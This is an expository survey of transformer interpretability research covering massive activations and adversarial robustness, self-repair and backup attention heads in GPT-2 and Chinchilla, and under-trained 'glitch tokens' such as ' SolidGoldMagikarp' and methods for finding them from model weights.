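Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that spikes are useful because they make a network harder to fool with small changes to its input. A ReLU neuron with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and bias $b$ switches on or off where $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b=0$. The distance from an input $\mathbf{x}$ to that boundary is

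$$\frac{|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b|}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

If one entry of $\mathbf{x}$ is huge and the neuron gives it enough weight, the boundary is far away, and a small disturbance won't switch the neuron. Fahradyan and colleagues found that large activations and robustness increased together during training in several kinds of network, including some without attention. Zeroing the four largest activations of a small language model reduced the share of its predictions that survived an attack from 59% to 2%, while zeroing four random activations reduced it only to 57%.

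This test can't separate robustness from general damage, because accuracy without an attack also fell, from 63% to 26%. The theory also leaves out normalisation, which prevents a spike from pushing a block's input further and further from the boundaries. But a spike shrinks the other entries, by a factor of about 22 in the earlier example, so it would also shrink small disturbances to them. Spikes could therefore still make the network more robust, though in a different way from the one the theory describes.

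In the language models that Fahradyan and colleagues studied, the large values appear at every token, so they resemble outlier dimensions more than the spikes at a few tokens in Llama-2. Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested models with such spikes.

The robustness account is an alternative to Shangwen Sun and colleagues' view that spikes are a by-product of one way of arranging normalisation. Perplexity cannot show which is right, since a model might predict ordinary text well and still be vulnerable to attack. If spikes provide robustness, attacks should succeed more often against the DynamicTanh model than against the baseline, unless that design protects the model in some other way. Fahradyan and colleagues also do not explain why training produces a few huge activations instead of many moderately large ones.

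### Why theories of initialisation did not predict the spikes

Researchers use theories of signal propagation to calculate how activations and gradients grow or shrink as they pass through an untrained network. They then choose random starting weights that keep both in a range where the network can learn.

Such a theory describes a network that doesn't yet have massive activations. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) examined saved copies of nine Pythia models from different points in training. None had massive activations at the start. By the end, the largest activation was 83 times the median in the smallest model (14 million parameters) and 3,200 times the median in the largest (12 billion).

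In a wide network with random weights, each channel's value is a sum of many small, nearly independent terms, so the values roughly follow a bell curve. The largest of 4,096 such values would usually be about four times the typical size. A value a thousand times the typical size requires coordinated weights, which only training produces.

Theories of this kind also tend to track average sizes, which can hide a few very large entries. A vector with two entries of 1,000 and 4,094 entries of 1 has a root-mean-square size of about 22. A vector whose entries are all 22 has about the same root-mean-square size but no outliers. A theory could correctly predict that the residual stream will grow without predicting that the growth will be in two channels.

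Normalisation may have made spikes seem even less likely. Mingjie Sun and colleagues remark that the values reach 15,000 in Llama-2-70B "despite the presence of normalization layers". But in Llama models, normalisation rescales only the input to each block, and the residual stream itself can grow without limit. In 2020 Xiong and colleagues gave theoretical support for this arrangement, called pre-norm, by showing that it keeps gradients well behaved at initialisation. Their analysis was about the start of training, so it didn't cover how large activations could become in a trained model.

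Fahradyan and colleagues note that He and colleagues (2024) later linked the growth of outliers to signal propagation, as well as to normalisation and optimisation. This shows that the theory's concepts can help explain outliers, but outliers were already well known by then.

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues argue that spikes can be predicted from a model's design. They fitted a curve with five adjustable numbers to the growth of the largest activation in each layer, then trained standard statistical models to predict those numbers from features such as depth and the number of heads. The predictions explained 85% of the variation in the level where the curve settles, but only about 6% in the number that mainly determines when it peaks. All the data came from one family of models with similar proportions, so the method may not work for other designs. It also relies on data from trained networks,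 so it is not a derivation from first principles.

One earlier result may count as a partial forerunner. Dettmers and colleagues credit Gao and colleagues (2019) with proving a theoretical relationship between outliers, layer normalisation and token frequency, two years before the reports of outlier dimensions in BERT and GPT-2. But a general relationship falls well short of predicting nearly constant values in two channels at the first token. Massive activations are therefore closer to the "unstated" grade than superposition or attention sinks are.

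By 2019, someone who knew about attention sinks could have worked out that a huge activation would keep a token's input nearly the same in every later block, because the residual stream preserves whatever a block adds and normalisation shrinks the other entries to almost nothing when a few are very large. From this they could conclude that a huge activation would work as a way to make a sink, but not that training would produce one, and the DynamicTanh model formed its sinks another way.

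## Components that seem to compensate when others are removed

Removing the attention heads that appear to produce a language model's answer sometimes does very little, even though zeroing a few massive activations can ruin the model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across this in *Interpretability in the Wild* while studying how GPT-2 small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They scored the model by subtracting the other name's logit from the right name's. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

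Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use that signal to make later heads attend less to "John". Three heads near the end of the model, which they called name movers, then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Several kinds of head in this circuit came in multiple copies, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages from sentences of the same form about three unrelated people, which kept the grammar but erased the information about who should receive the drink. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, were now writing the right name to the output.

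In the intact model, only four of the backups behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and two mostly copied "John".

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that turns off random parts of a network at each step. A network trained this way has to work when any one part is missing, so it would benefit from backups.

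### A larger model trained without dropout

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they removed one attention or feed-forward block at a time by replacing its output with the output it had produced on other prompts.

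To gauge a block's importance, they measured both how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's top prediction and how far that logit falls when the block is removed. In most layers, the logit fell by less than the block had contributed. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, since removing a block might also disrupt later ones.

The later blocks were changing their outputs. In one example, removing the attention block of layer 18 made the attention block of layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The late feed-forward blocks, which often lower the logit of the top prediction in the intact model, also lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

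DeepMind had trained this model without dropout or any technique that skips whole layers, so dropout can't be the general explanation, though it might still strengthen the effect in models that use it. A model in ordinary use never loses an attention block, so parameters that protect against such a loss look wasted. McGrath and colleagues speculated that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that still work without them, but they did not test this.

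### Measuring what the rest of the network restores

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, gave the discrepancy a precise definition. A head's direct effect is the amount that its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, with everything else held fixed. Self-repair is the change in the logit after an ablation, minus the change in the head's direct effect:

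$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit, and ablating it brings this effect to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. If the logit instead falls by 0.7, self-repair is $-0.2$, meaning that changes in later components lowered the logit further. The definition includes anything that makes the logit fall less, whether or not another component has taken over the head's function.

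Earlier studies had used narrow tasks or removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for the others. They looked mainly at the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. It could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's direct effect on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

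Some of the repaired heads had no later component that could have compensated. Pythia models run the attention and feed-forward blocks of each layer side by side, so only the final normalisation comes after the heads of the last layer. This normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. If an ablation changes the factor to $S'$, the logit of a last-layer head's correct token changes by

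$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Removing a head usually shortens the stream, because the head's output tends to point the same way as the outputs of other components that predict the same token. Dividing by a smaller number then enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the logit was 15, the head's direct effect was 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The rescaling adds $0.02 \times 15 = 0.3$, the loss of the head subtracts 0.51, and the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in length produces all the self-repair in the earlier example, without any change in the other components' outputs.

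Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They call the figure directional because they had to cap extreme values between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. Elsewhere they describe it as possibly 30% of the self-repair, which would be less than 30% of the direct effect whenever the repair is incomplete. The ablation method also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, replacing the head's output with its output from other text shortened the residual stream on 91% of the selected tokens, while setting the output to zero shortened it on all of them.

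Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual neurons. For example, an early head might add 1 to a logit and a later neuron might subtract 0.7 in response, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 although the head's direct effect was 1. They call the subtraction erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

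A few neurons often accounted for much of this self-repair. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that contributed most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for self-repair on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

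### A head that suppresses copying

A better-understood case of erasure comes from GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found two heads that lowered the logit of the correct name, and speculated that this kept the model from being overconfident. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues later worked out what one of these heads, head 7 of layer 10, does on ordinary text (*Copy Suppression*, 2023).

When the model reads "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love", and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. They checked the head's weights across the whole vocabulary and found that, for 85% of tokens, attending to the token makes it one of the ten the head suppresses most. When they deleted everything the head does except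 copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

Copy suppression can produce self-repair without a backup component. When the name movers predict "Mary", a copy suppression head lowers the logit of "Mary". If a researcher removes the name movers, the head has less to suppress, so the logit falls by less than the name movers' own contribution. The two copy suppression heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads in the sentences about Mary and John.

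Unlike the suppressing heads, the backup heads raise the logit of names they attend to. They attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, and more when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues could not fully identify the signal that controls this. The signal that controls the suppressing heads lies partly in the direction that raises the logit of "Mary", but when the researchers removed that direction from the signal reaching the backup heads, most of those heads behaved about the same.

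*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also separates backup from copy suppression, in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one at a time, the backup response grew while copy suppression faded almost to nothing. They then left the heads in place and only subtracted their direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads responded, but the backup heads barely did. Whatever triggers the backup heads in this model seems to reach them less directly.

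### A standing opposition that ablation releases

All of these studies compared an intact network with a damaged one. Comparing only these two conditions can't show whether a later component switches on when it is needed or was responding all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a later unit already opposes the signal in the intact model, and that ablation merely releases that opposition.

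To test this, Ahmad and colleagues changed a signal gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer.

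Let $m$ be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ then corresponds to a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on its false partner, so $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. On the true statement, leaving the neuron at 6 gives a dose of 1. Setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0, which removes the difference between true and false. Setting it to 2 gives a dose of $-1$, which makes it signal "false" as strongly as it does on the false partner.

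Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of $-2$. A researcher who did this to delete the neuron's signal would push the model towards "false" harder than the false statement itself does. The same ablation would give a different dose on another pair of statements, because the two activations would differ. This variation may account for some of the noise in earlier measurements.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the right verdict. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, with the core shifted by the corresponding amount, and recorded how much the margin between the two verdicts shrank. Within the natural range of doses, from $-1$ to 1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

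$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The term $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution when the core signals neither answer. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the unit responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a counterweight if its slope is negative and a relay if its slope is positive.

For one neuron in Llama on true statements, $\mathrm{own}_r$ is $-0.011$ and $\gamma_r$ is $-0.032$. In the intact model its contribution is therefore $-0.043$, a slight push against the right verdict. At a dose of 0 this shrinks to $-0.011$. At $-1$ it becomes $+0.021$, because the core now favours the wrong verdict and the neuron still pushes against the core. Someone who saw only the two ends would conclude that a harmful neuron had become a helpful one in response to damage, yet the formula is the same throughout. (This neuron is a minor influence, but a counterweight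 in Gemma restored between 17% and 25% of what inverting the core had erased.)

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 units that come after the core and whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. Of these, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero. The ratio of counterweights to relays depends on which units were chosen, so it may not hold for a model's other units. A slope can also be reliably different from zero even if the line fits the data poorly.

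Ahmad and colleagues tested the lines by fitting them at doses of 1, 0 and $-1$ and predicting the contributions at $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points did better, as did joining neighbouring measurements. The evidence supports a smooth and nearly linear response, not an exact law. Beyond the natural range, the response levels off and the formula usually fails.

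Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether normalisation could explain the change. Rescaling multiplies a contribution by a positive number, so it can't turn opposition into support. For three prominent counterweights in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change at any dose where it acted in the right direction. This doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30%, because deleting a component usually shortens the residual stream, whereas swapping in the opposite signal need not. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their 4.5% ceiling does not apply to deletion.

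Their main experiments cover one task and read the verdict at a single position. As a check, they applied the method to the sentences about Mary and John, treating the two name movers in the earlier layer as the core. Of the ten heads from the published circuit that this core could influence, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 7 of layer 10, the copy suppressor, had a slope of $-0.89$, seven times larger than any other. Two of the remaining heads barely responded. The last was the second suppressing head, which partly depends on the first. Its response was curved until the researchers also controlled the first suppressor.

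Five of the seven were backup heads, and calling these "counterweights" can mislead. A negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the name movers contribute less, as one would expect of a backup. The head need not oppose the right answer in the intact model. The new claim is that the response is gradual and uses connections that already operate in the intact model. That fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that name movers draw the backups' attention away from the name. Ahmad and colleagues also found that heads responded more strongly when their query weights, which help determine where a head attends, lined up better with what the name movers write. They found no such relationship for the key and value weights.

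### Treating backups as part of the circuit

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, treat backups as real machinery that a description of the model should include. A perfectly dormant backup does nothing in the intact model, so removing it alone has no effect, and this kind of test can't distinguish it from an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing each head twice, once with the main heads present and once after removing them. A backup is a head whose effect grows:

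$$\mathrm{comp}_u(\mathcal{S}) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } \mathcal{S}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of main heads, $u$ is the candidate, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the removal changes the model's output probabilities.

In GPT-2 small, they used the three name movers as $\mathcal{S}$ and tested whether the score could find the eight known backups. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing. When they started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. The score therefore identifies heads connected with the name movers rather than heads that react to any disturbance.

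The eight known backups aren't a fully independent benchmark, since Wang and colleagues also found them by removing the name movers and looking for heads that changed. But Gong and colleagues also tested the heads they had found in other ways. When they removed the name movers and froze these heads at their original outputs, the model became much worse at choosing the right name. Adding the heads to an incomplete description of the circuit roughly halved a measure of what it left out, from 0.47 to 0.24. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, adding heads found this way completed a circuit better than adding the same number of random heads.

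The freezing experiment shows that changes in these heads sustain the behaviour, but both accounts predict that. Freezing would stop dormant backups from switching on, and it would also stop heads with a standing response to the name movers from increasing their contribution. Disrupting the name movers gradually separates the accounts better, because a head that switches on only after a serious loss should not react to a small one. The nearly straight lines in GPT-2 favour a standing response, but they are averages over 300 pairs of sentences, which could look smooth even if a head switched on at different amounts of disruption in different sentences.

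The accounts differ less on what a useful description of the circuit should include. A reader who knew only which heads matter in the intact model would wrongly predict that removing the name movers destroys the behaviour. The description also needs to include the later heads and how they respond to the removal, whether or not they are called backups.

### What earlier work had suggested

Several older ideas made it plausible that a network could survive the loss of a part. Dropout, which Srivastava and colleagues described in 2014, provides the most direct argument, since a network trained with random units silenced should tolerate missing ones. Anyone could have applied this argument to GPT-2 before 2022, but it gave no reason to expect the Hydra effect in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout.

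In 2016, Veit and colleagues deleted layers from image classifiers with residual streams. According to McGrath and colleagues' summary, these networks behaved like ensembles of shallower networks, and their layers often did not depend on one another. Such independence explains why damage stays limited, but it also rules out compensation. If later layers don't depend on the deleted one, their outputs stay the same, and the network loses only the deleted layer's direct effect.

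Michel and colleagues showed in 2019 that removing individual attention heads often has little effect on performance. Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may be part of the reason. But a head can also be dispensable because it was doing nothing, for example if it sent most of its attention to a sink. Measuring performance after pruning can't distinguish these cases.

Biologists call the ability of different structures to perform the same function degeneracy, and geneticists know that disabling a gene may have little visible effect because another gene compensates for its loss. These facts were a good reason to doubt that a component does little just because removing it has little effect. But they were not a prediction about transformers, which do not grow or adapt between the removal and the measurement.

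The closest earlier idea is that each layer improves a running estimate of the answer, which Greff and colleagues proposed in 2017 for highway and residual networks. Rushing and Nanda point out that compensation follows from this idea, because if several heads can do a job and each acts only when it still needs doing, removing an early head leaves the job to a later one. In support, they found that the backup heads began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But nothing seems to compensate for removing some heads with basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, so the idea can't cover every component.

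The training objective gives another reason to expect later components to limit strong predictions. Suppose only two names are possible and the model gives one a logit 3.56 higher than the other, the average gap in Wang and colleagues' test. Doubling the gap would lower the loss by 0.027 if the model is right and raise it by 3.53 if it is wrong. Doubling would thus increase the average loss if the model is wrong more than about once in 130 cases. When earlier heads have already made a strong prediction, later ones can lower the loss by adding less to it or by reducing it. McDougall and colleagues list avoiding overconfidence among several possible reasons for copy suppression, but did not test which is right.

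These pieces were available before 2022, and self-repair follows from them by a fairly short argument. Nobody seems to have drawn that conclusion, so "unassembled" is the best grade. The argument doesn't show which heads will respond, or whether they will copy the right answer more or suppress it less. It also doesn't show that part of the effect comes from normalisation, though that could have been worked out from the normalisation formula.

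### The assumption behind the surprise

McGrath and colleagues were surprised because they expected that removing an important component would do a lot of damage. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, because later blocks respond to the altered stream and can add to the damage or reduce it. In Rushing and Nanda's example, the 0.5 measures what the head adds in the intact network, and the 0.2 measures how the network performs without it.

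Much of the surprise therefore came from treating importance as a single quantity that either measurement would reveal. Correcting that assumption doesn't explain why changes in the later layers of several families of models tend to reduce the damage, rather than worsening it equally often or varying without any pattern. Training produces this tendency. The results from gradual doses suggest that it exists before anyone removes anything, and that "repair" describes the researcher's intervention better than it describes the network.

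## Vocabulary entries that make a model misbehave

Some entries in a language model's vocabulary rarely or never occur in its training text. A few of these, called glitch tokens, make the model behave erratically when they appear in a prompt. The few tokens that did not produce a massive activation in Llama-2-7B were also mostly rare or absent in its training text.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found glitch tokens by accident while clustering the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that uses GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The tokens closest to the cluster centres were repeatedly the same few odd strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the space is part of the token), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". This was surprising because tokens with related meanings tend to have nearby embeddings, so the token closest to a cluster's centre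 should be typical of that cluster, but these strings usually weren't members of it.

Many of these tokens lay close to the centre of the vocabulary. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), a follow-up post, reports that " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.063 from the centre of GPT-J's embeddings, while the average token was 1.003 away. A token this central can be the closest token to the centres of many clusters at once. Suppose the members of each cluster lie 0.9 from its centre, and each cluster's centre lies 0.5 from the centre of the vocabulary. A token at the centre of the vocabulary is then 0.5 from every cluster's centre, closer than any of the cluster's members.

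When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it returned "distribute". They then tried glitch tokens like this one on a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Its outputs included claims not to have heard, different glitch tokens, and unrelated words spelled out letter by letter. When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it returned "You're a jerk", and one of its outputs for " guiActiveUn" was "You are a banana". Some prompts produced different outputs on different runs, even at a setting where the model should always choose the most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations had almost equal logits, so tiny rounding errors determined which one was chosen.

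To find more, they asked GPT-3 to repeat every entry in the vocabulary, then passed the few thousand failures to ChatGPT, which left 374 tokens. They judged 133 of them truly weird and the other 241 merely confused, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT returned as "website". They found no sharp boundary between the groups. Other people were already trading observations about " SolidGoldMagikarp" in *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a thread dated 2 February.

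A more controlled test gave three models examples of strings being copied and then one of 85 glitch tokens to copy.

| Model | Glitch tokens | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

An unfamiliar string isn't enough to cause the failure. GPT-J copied every nonsense string, although it had presumably never seen most of them. A tokenizer splits a random string into short, familiar pieces that the model can copy one at a time, whereas a glitch token reaches the model as a single vector with no visible parts.

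### How a useless string gets into the vocabulary

A separate program builds the vocabulary before training begins. GPT-2 and most later models use a method called byte-pair encoding. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and the method starts with one entry for each of these numbers. It counts every pair of neighbouring entries in a sample of text, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new entry, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

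Suppose the letters z, q and x occur only in the string "zqx", which appears 1,000 times. The pairs "zq" and "qx" then each have a count of 1,000. If the program merges "zq" first, the pair "zq" and "x" also has a count of 1,000, so the program may add "zqx" as well. The tokenizer then turns the string into the single token "zqx". The entry "zq" stays in the vocabulary, but this string no longer produces it.

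GPT-2's vocabulary contains many entries left over from building longer ones. For example, " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" are numbered 42,089 and 42,090, as expected if the second was built from the first.

The longer string can go unused too if the developers train the model on different text that leaves out the pages where "zqx" appeared. Rumbelow and Watkins offered this as a partial explanation for the glitch tokens, many of which looked as if they came from the inner workings of online shops ("BuyableInstoreAndOnline"), Reddit threads, or game log files. They suggested that OpenAI had selected the model's training text more carefully than the text used to build the vocabulary.

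Readers soon traced some of the strings to their sources. A commenter on the LessWrong post *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* found the code of a bot that maintained a "Hall of Counters" for a Reddit community devoted to counting. Several glitch tokens were the names of that community's most active members.

Byte-pair encoding counts how often a string occurs and ignores how many documents it comes from, so a handful of user names could end up among 50,257 entries. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, could check this for StarCoder2, a model for writing code, because its developers published the text used to build its vocabulary. A single file that repeated placeholder Latin without spaces had produced several long, useless entries. Another file, a list of word-game solutions sorted by dialect, had contributed Swiss German words.

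### What training does to an absent token

A language model has an input embedding for each token, which it looks up when the token appears in the text, and an output embedding, which it uses to calculate the token's logit as a possible next token. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same vector for both, called tied embeddings, while others, including GPT-J, use separate vectors.

Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the normalised residual stream at the end of the model and $\mathbf{w}_v$ the output embedding of token $v$. The logit of $v$ is $\mathbf{w}_v\cdot\mathbf{h}$, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_v$. If the correct next token is $t$, the loss is $-\log p_t$, and its gradient is

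$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{w}_v} = (p_v - y_v)\,\mathbf{h}$$

where $y_v$ is 1 if $v$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. When $v$ is correct, a training step moves $\mathbf{w}_v$ towards $\mathbf{h}$. An absent token is never correct, so every step moves it the other way:

$$\mathbf{w}_v \leftarrow \mathbf{w}_v - \eta\,p_v\,\mathbf{h}$$

Each update moves all absent tokens in the same direction, by an amount that depends on the token. If the average of $\mathbf{h}$ over the training text isn't zero, these steps accumulate in the direction opposite to that average, so the tokens drift together. The drift slows over time because each step is proportional to $p_v$, which falls along with the logit.

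Suppose that $\mathbf{h}$ alternates between $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and that two absent tokens start at opposite points, $(0, 0.2)$ and $(0, -0.2)$. The second coordinates of the steps roughly cancel, while the first coordinates add up. Once both tokens have moved by $-1$ along the first coordinate, they are at $(-1, 0.2)$ and $(-1, -0.2)$. The cosine of the angle between them has risen from $-1$ to 0.92, and each token's logit is either $-2.8$ or $-3.2$, depending on $\mathbf{h}$. Land and Bartolo suggest that the model can learn to keep a constant component in its residual stream, which gives all these tokens very negative logits.

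Separate input embeddings have a simpler history. The model never looks up the embedding of an absent token, so the loss doesn't depend on it and its gradient is exactly zero. The only thing that can change it is weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step to discourage large values:

$$\mathbf{e}_v \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\mathbf{e}_v$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.0003 and a decay strength $\lambda$ of 0.1, an absent token's embedding would shrink to about 5% of its original length in 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, it keeps its random starting value. The input embeddings of untrained tokens are close to zero in version 1.7 of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but not in version 1, which had no weight decay. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, weight decay applies only to weights that the current batch of text uses, which leaves unused embeddings short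 but not near zero.

A short embedding can still cause problems because each block normalises its input. The first block can scale what remains of the embedding back up to full length and process a direction that training never gave a meaning. To repeat the token, the model must also give a high probability to an output whose logit training has only ever pushed down. Either problem alone could explain why a model fails to repeat the token.

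In a model with tied embeddings, the drift of the output vector also moves the input vector. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post argued that this accounts for much of what they saw in GPT-2. It can't account for all of it, because GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL both tie their embeddings, yet the glitch tokens lay near the centre of the vocabulary in GPT-2 small and among the tokens farthest from it in GPT-2 XL. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the two models' embeddings were initialised differently, but did not test this.

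### Finding the tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo turned these patterns into a search method. For models with separate embeddings, they rank tokens by the length of the input embedding, since a very short one suggests that training never used it. For models with tied embeddings, they use the common drift. They start from a few entries that are almost certainly untrained, such as spare slots in the vocabulary, and average their output embeddings to get a reference direction $\mathbf{u}$. Every token then gets the score

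$$1 - \frac{\mathbf{w}_v\cdot\mathbf{u}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_v\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert}$$

A score near zero means that the token points the same way as the untrained entries.

They then test the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious values. For each token, they give the model three repetitive prompts that would lead it to output any normal token, and they count the token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% on all three. The method leaves out fragments of characters and entries that the tokenizer can never produce, because neither fits into an ordinary prompt.

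OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare the scores with how often each token occurs in it. The two were strongly related across the full range of frequencies, not just among the rarest tokens. They also ran the prompts on nearly all of OLMo's vocabulary, 49,575 tokens, and confirmed 191. Testing only the top 2% had found 175 of these, so the shortcut missed only 16.

In most of the models examined, between 5% and 50% of the tested tokens failed, or about 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. One exception was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, which had 2,450 tokens confirmed to fail, or 1.6% of its vocabulary. Its developers had adopted a large vocabulary from OpenAI and extended it by about half.

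If mismatched text explains under-trained tokens, a model should have many more of them when its developers borrowed the vocabulary from somewhere else. Several open models allow this comparison.

| Model | Source of vocabulary | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Its own | 49 | 999 |
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 | 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 | 999 |
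| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own | 10 | 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 | GPT-NeoX | 178 | 993 |

GPT-NeoX had the fewest of these entries, and its developers built its vocabulary from the same text they used to train the model. OLMo used almost the same vocabulary but trained on different text, and it had about eighteen times as many. GPT-J used GPT-2's vocabulary and had three to four times as many as GPT-2. These comparisons are imperfect because the models also differ in size and training. In particular, OLMo and GPT-NeoX treat weight decay differently, which Land and Bartolo think may affect how badly a rare token behaves. But both models with borrowed vocabularies had more of these entries, and the differences are large.

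Whether a token is a glitch token depends on the model as well as the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp", the most famous example, as a glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, the model whose vocabulary introduced it. GPT-2 may have seen the name often enough in training to learn to output it, at least in response to the test's very repetitive prompts.

### Failures that rarity does not explain

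Some tokens fail although they are common. Jamba, a model from the company AI21, gave its start-of-text marker a probability of about $10^{-8}$ in the confirmation test, even though the marker appears throughout training. It appears only as input, so the model is never trained to predict it. The derivation above covers this case because the output embedding depends on how often a token is the right answer. Rumbelow and Watkins's list also contains ".[", which is not rare in text where footnote markers follow full stops.

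Vocabulary and rarity also can't explain why two models from one family can have very different numbers of problem tokens. Google's Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B share a vocabulary, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 in the smaller model and 800 in the larger. They confirmed 306 in Cohere's Command R and 75 in the larger Command R+. But the larger versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 had slightly more than the smaller ones, so size doesn't reliably predict the number.

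Text embedding models, which turn a passage into one vector so that software can compare meanings, have a related problem. Chen and colleagues (2025) described "sticky tokens" that, when inserted repeatedly, pull the similarity between sentences towards a particular value. Many are unused or special vocabulary entries, but others are fragments of words from multilingual text.

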